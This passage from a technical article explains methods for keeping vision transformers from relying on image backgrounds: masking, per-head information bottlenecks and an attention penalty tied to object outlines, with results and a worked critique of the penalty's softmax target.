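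Blocking the background can also remove legitimate evidence. Open sea, for example, is good evidence for a ship, especially in a small or blurred picture. Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that this loss may have hurt their isolated-parts classifier, IsoPartFormer, on STL-10, a set of ten everyday classes that includes ships and aircraft. IsoPartFormer received only the object and reached 98.6%, while the best classifier with access to the background reached 99.7%.

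How much removing the background hurts accuracy depends on whether the background will be as informative in use as it was in training. Early masking made the bird classifiers more accurate on ordinary photographs, so the background there was mostly a distraction. iFAM is a compromise because its selector can use the sea to find the ship, but its predictor has to recognise the ship without most of the sea.

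### Charging for information between patches

A network can also learn to pass less information between patches in general, without a mask. Murphy put a small bottleneck after each of the 36 attention heads in a Tiny-size vision transformer. It turns the head's output for a patch, $\Delta$, into a noisy message $z$, then converts the message back before the layer adds it to the residual stream. The training loss charges for every message:

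$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\beta\sum \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\mid\Delta)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right)$$

The sum runs over all patches and heads. The KL divergence measures how far the message's distribution $q$ is from pure noise, $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$, and is zero if the message carries no information. The factor $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

All 36 heads transmitted information at $\beta=0.01$, four did at $\beta=4$, and only one did at $\beta=10$. The remaining head seemed to mark patches that resemble others in the image. When Murphy pasted 4, 16 or 64 copies of a patch elsewhere in the image, the head's message for that patch grew steadily stronger with the number of copies.

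Unrestricted attention adds 9 points to this network's accuracy. About one nat (1.44 bits) of communication for every ten patches was enough to gain 1 to 2 points, and one nat per patch gained about 2 more.

This method limits the total information but doesn't target a region. Each bottleneck comes after the head has already mixed content from all the patches, so it can't penalize content from the collar or the grass more heavily than the rest. The loss also favours whatever helps most on the training images, which may include a misleading background. Even a tight limit doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the region, since telling a red collar from a blue one takes only one bit.

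### Rewarding attention that stays on the object

Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki (2025), in *Learning Object Focused Attention*, do target regions. They use object outlines during training to penalise attention that leaves the object:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\lVert S''-B''\rVert_2$$

$S''$ contains the attention weights of the object patches, and $B''$ contains the weights they should have. The researchers build $B''$ by writing a 1 for each pair of patches from the same object class and a 0 for every other pair, then applying a softmax to each row. They set $\alpha$ to 0.7. They add the penalty in layers 1, 7 and 12 of a Base-size vision transformer. The trained model needs no outlines and runs as fast as an ordinary one.

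They trained on the COCO collection, where the task is to list all the objects in a photograph. To test the models, they used an image generator to replace the backgrounds of 5,000 photographs with oceans, deserts, forests, meadows and beaches. The standard Base model's mean average precision fell by 9.3 points, to 73.6, but with the penalty it fell by only 2.2 points, to 81.7. In a Large model, the penalty reduced the drop from 6.9 to 3.0 points.

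The model became much less sensitive to the background, but the penalty doesn't isolate the object. Trivedy and colleagues say that it pushes object patches towards zero attention on everything else. The formula as written has a different target, because a softmax turns a 0 into a positive weight. Suppose 40 of 196 patches belong to a dog. Each dog patch should then put this share of its attention outside the dog:

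$$\frac{156\,e^0}{40\,e^1+156\,e^0}\approx 0.59$$

Equal attention to all patches would put 80% on the background, so even a perfect fit would reduce attention to the background by only about a quarter. Replacing the zeros with minus infinity would give the intended target. But the penalty would still apply only to attention between patches in three of the 12 layers. The dog's tokens could attend to the background in the other nine layers, and a class token could attend to it in any layer.
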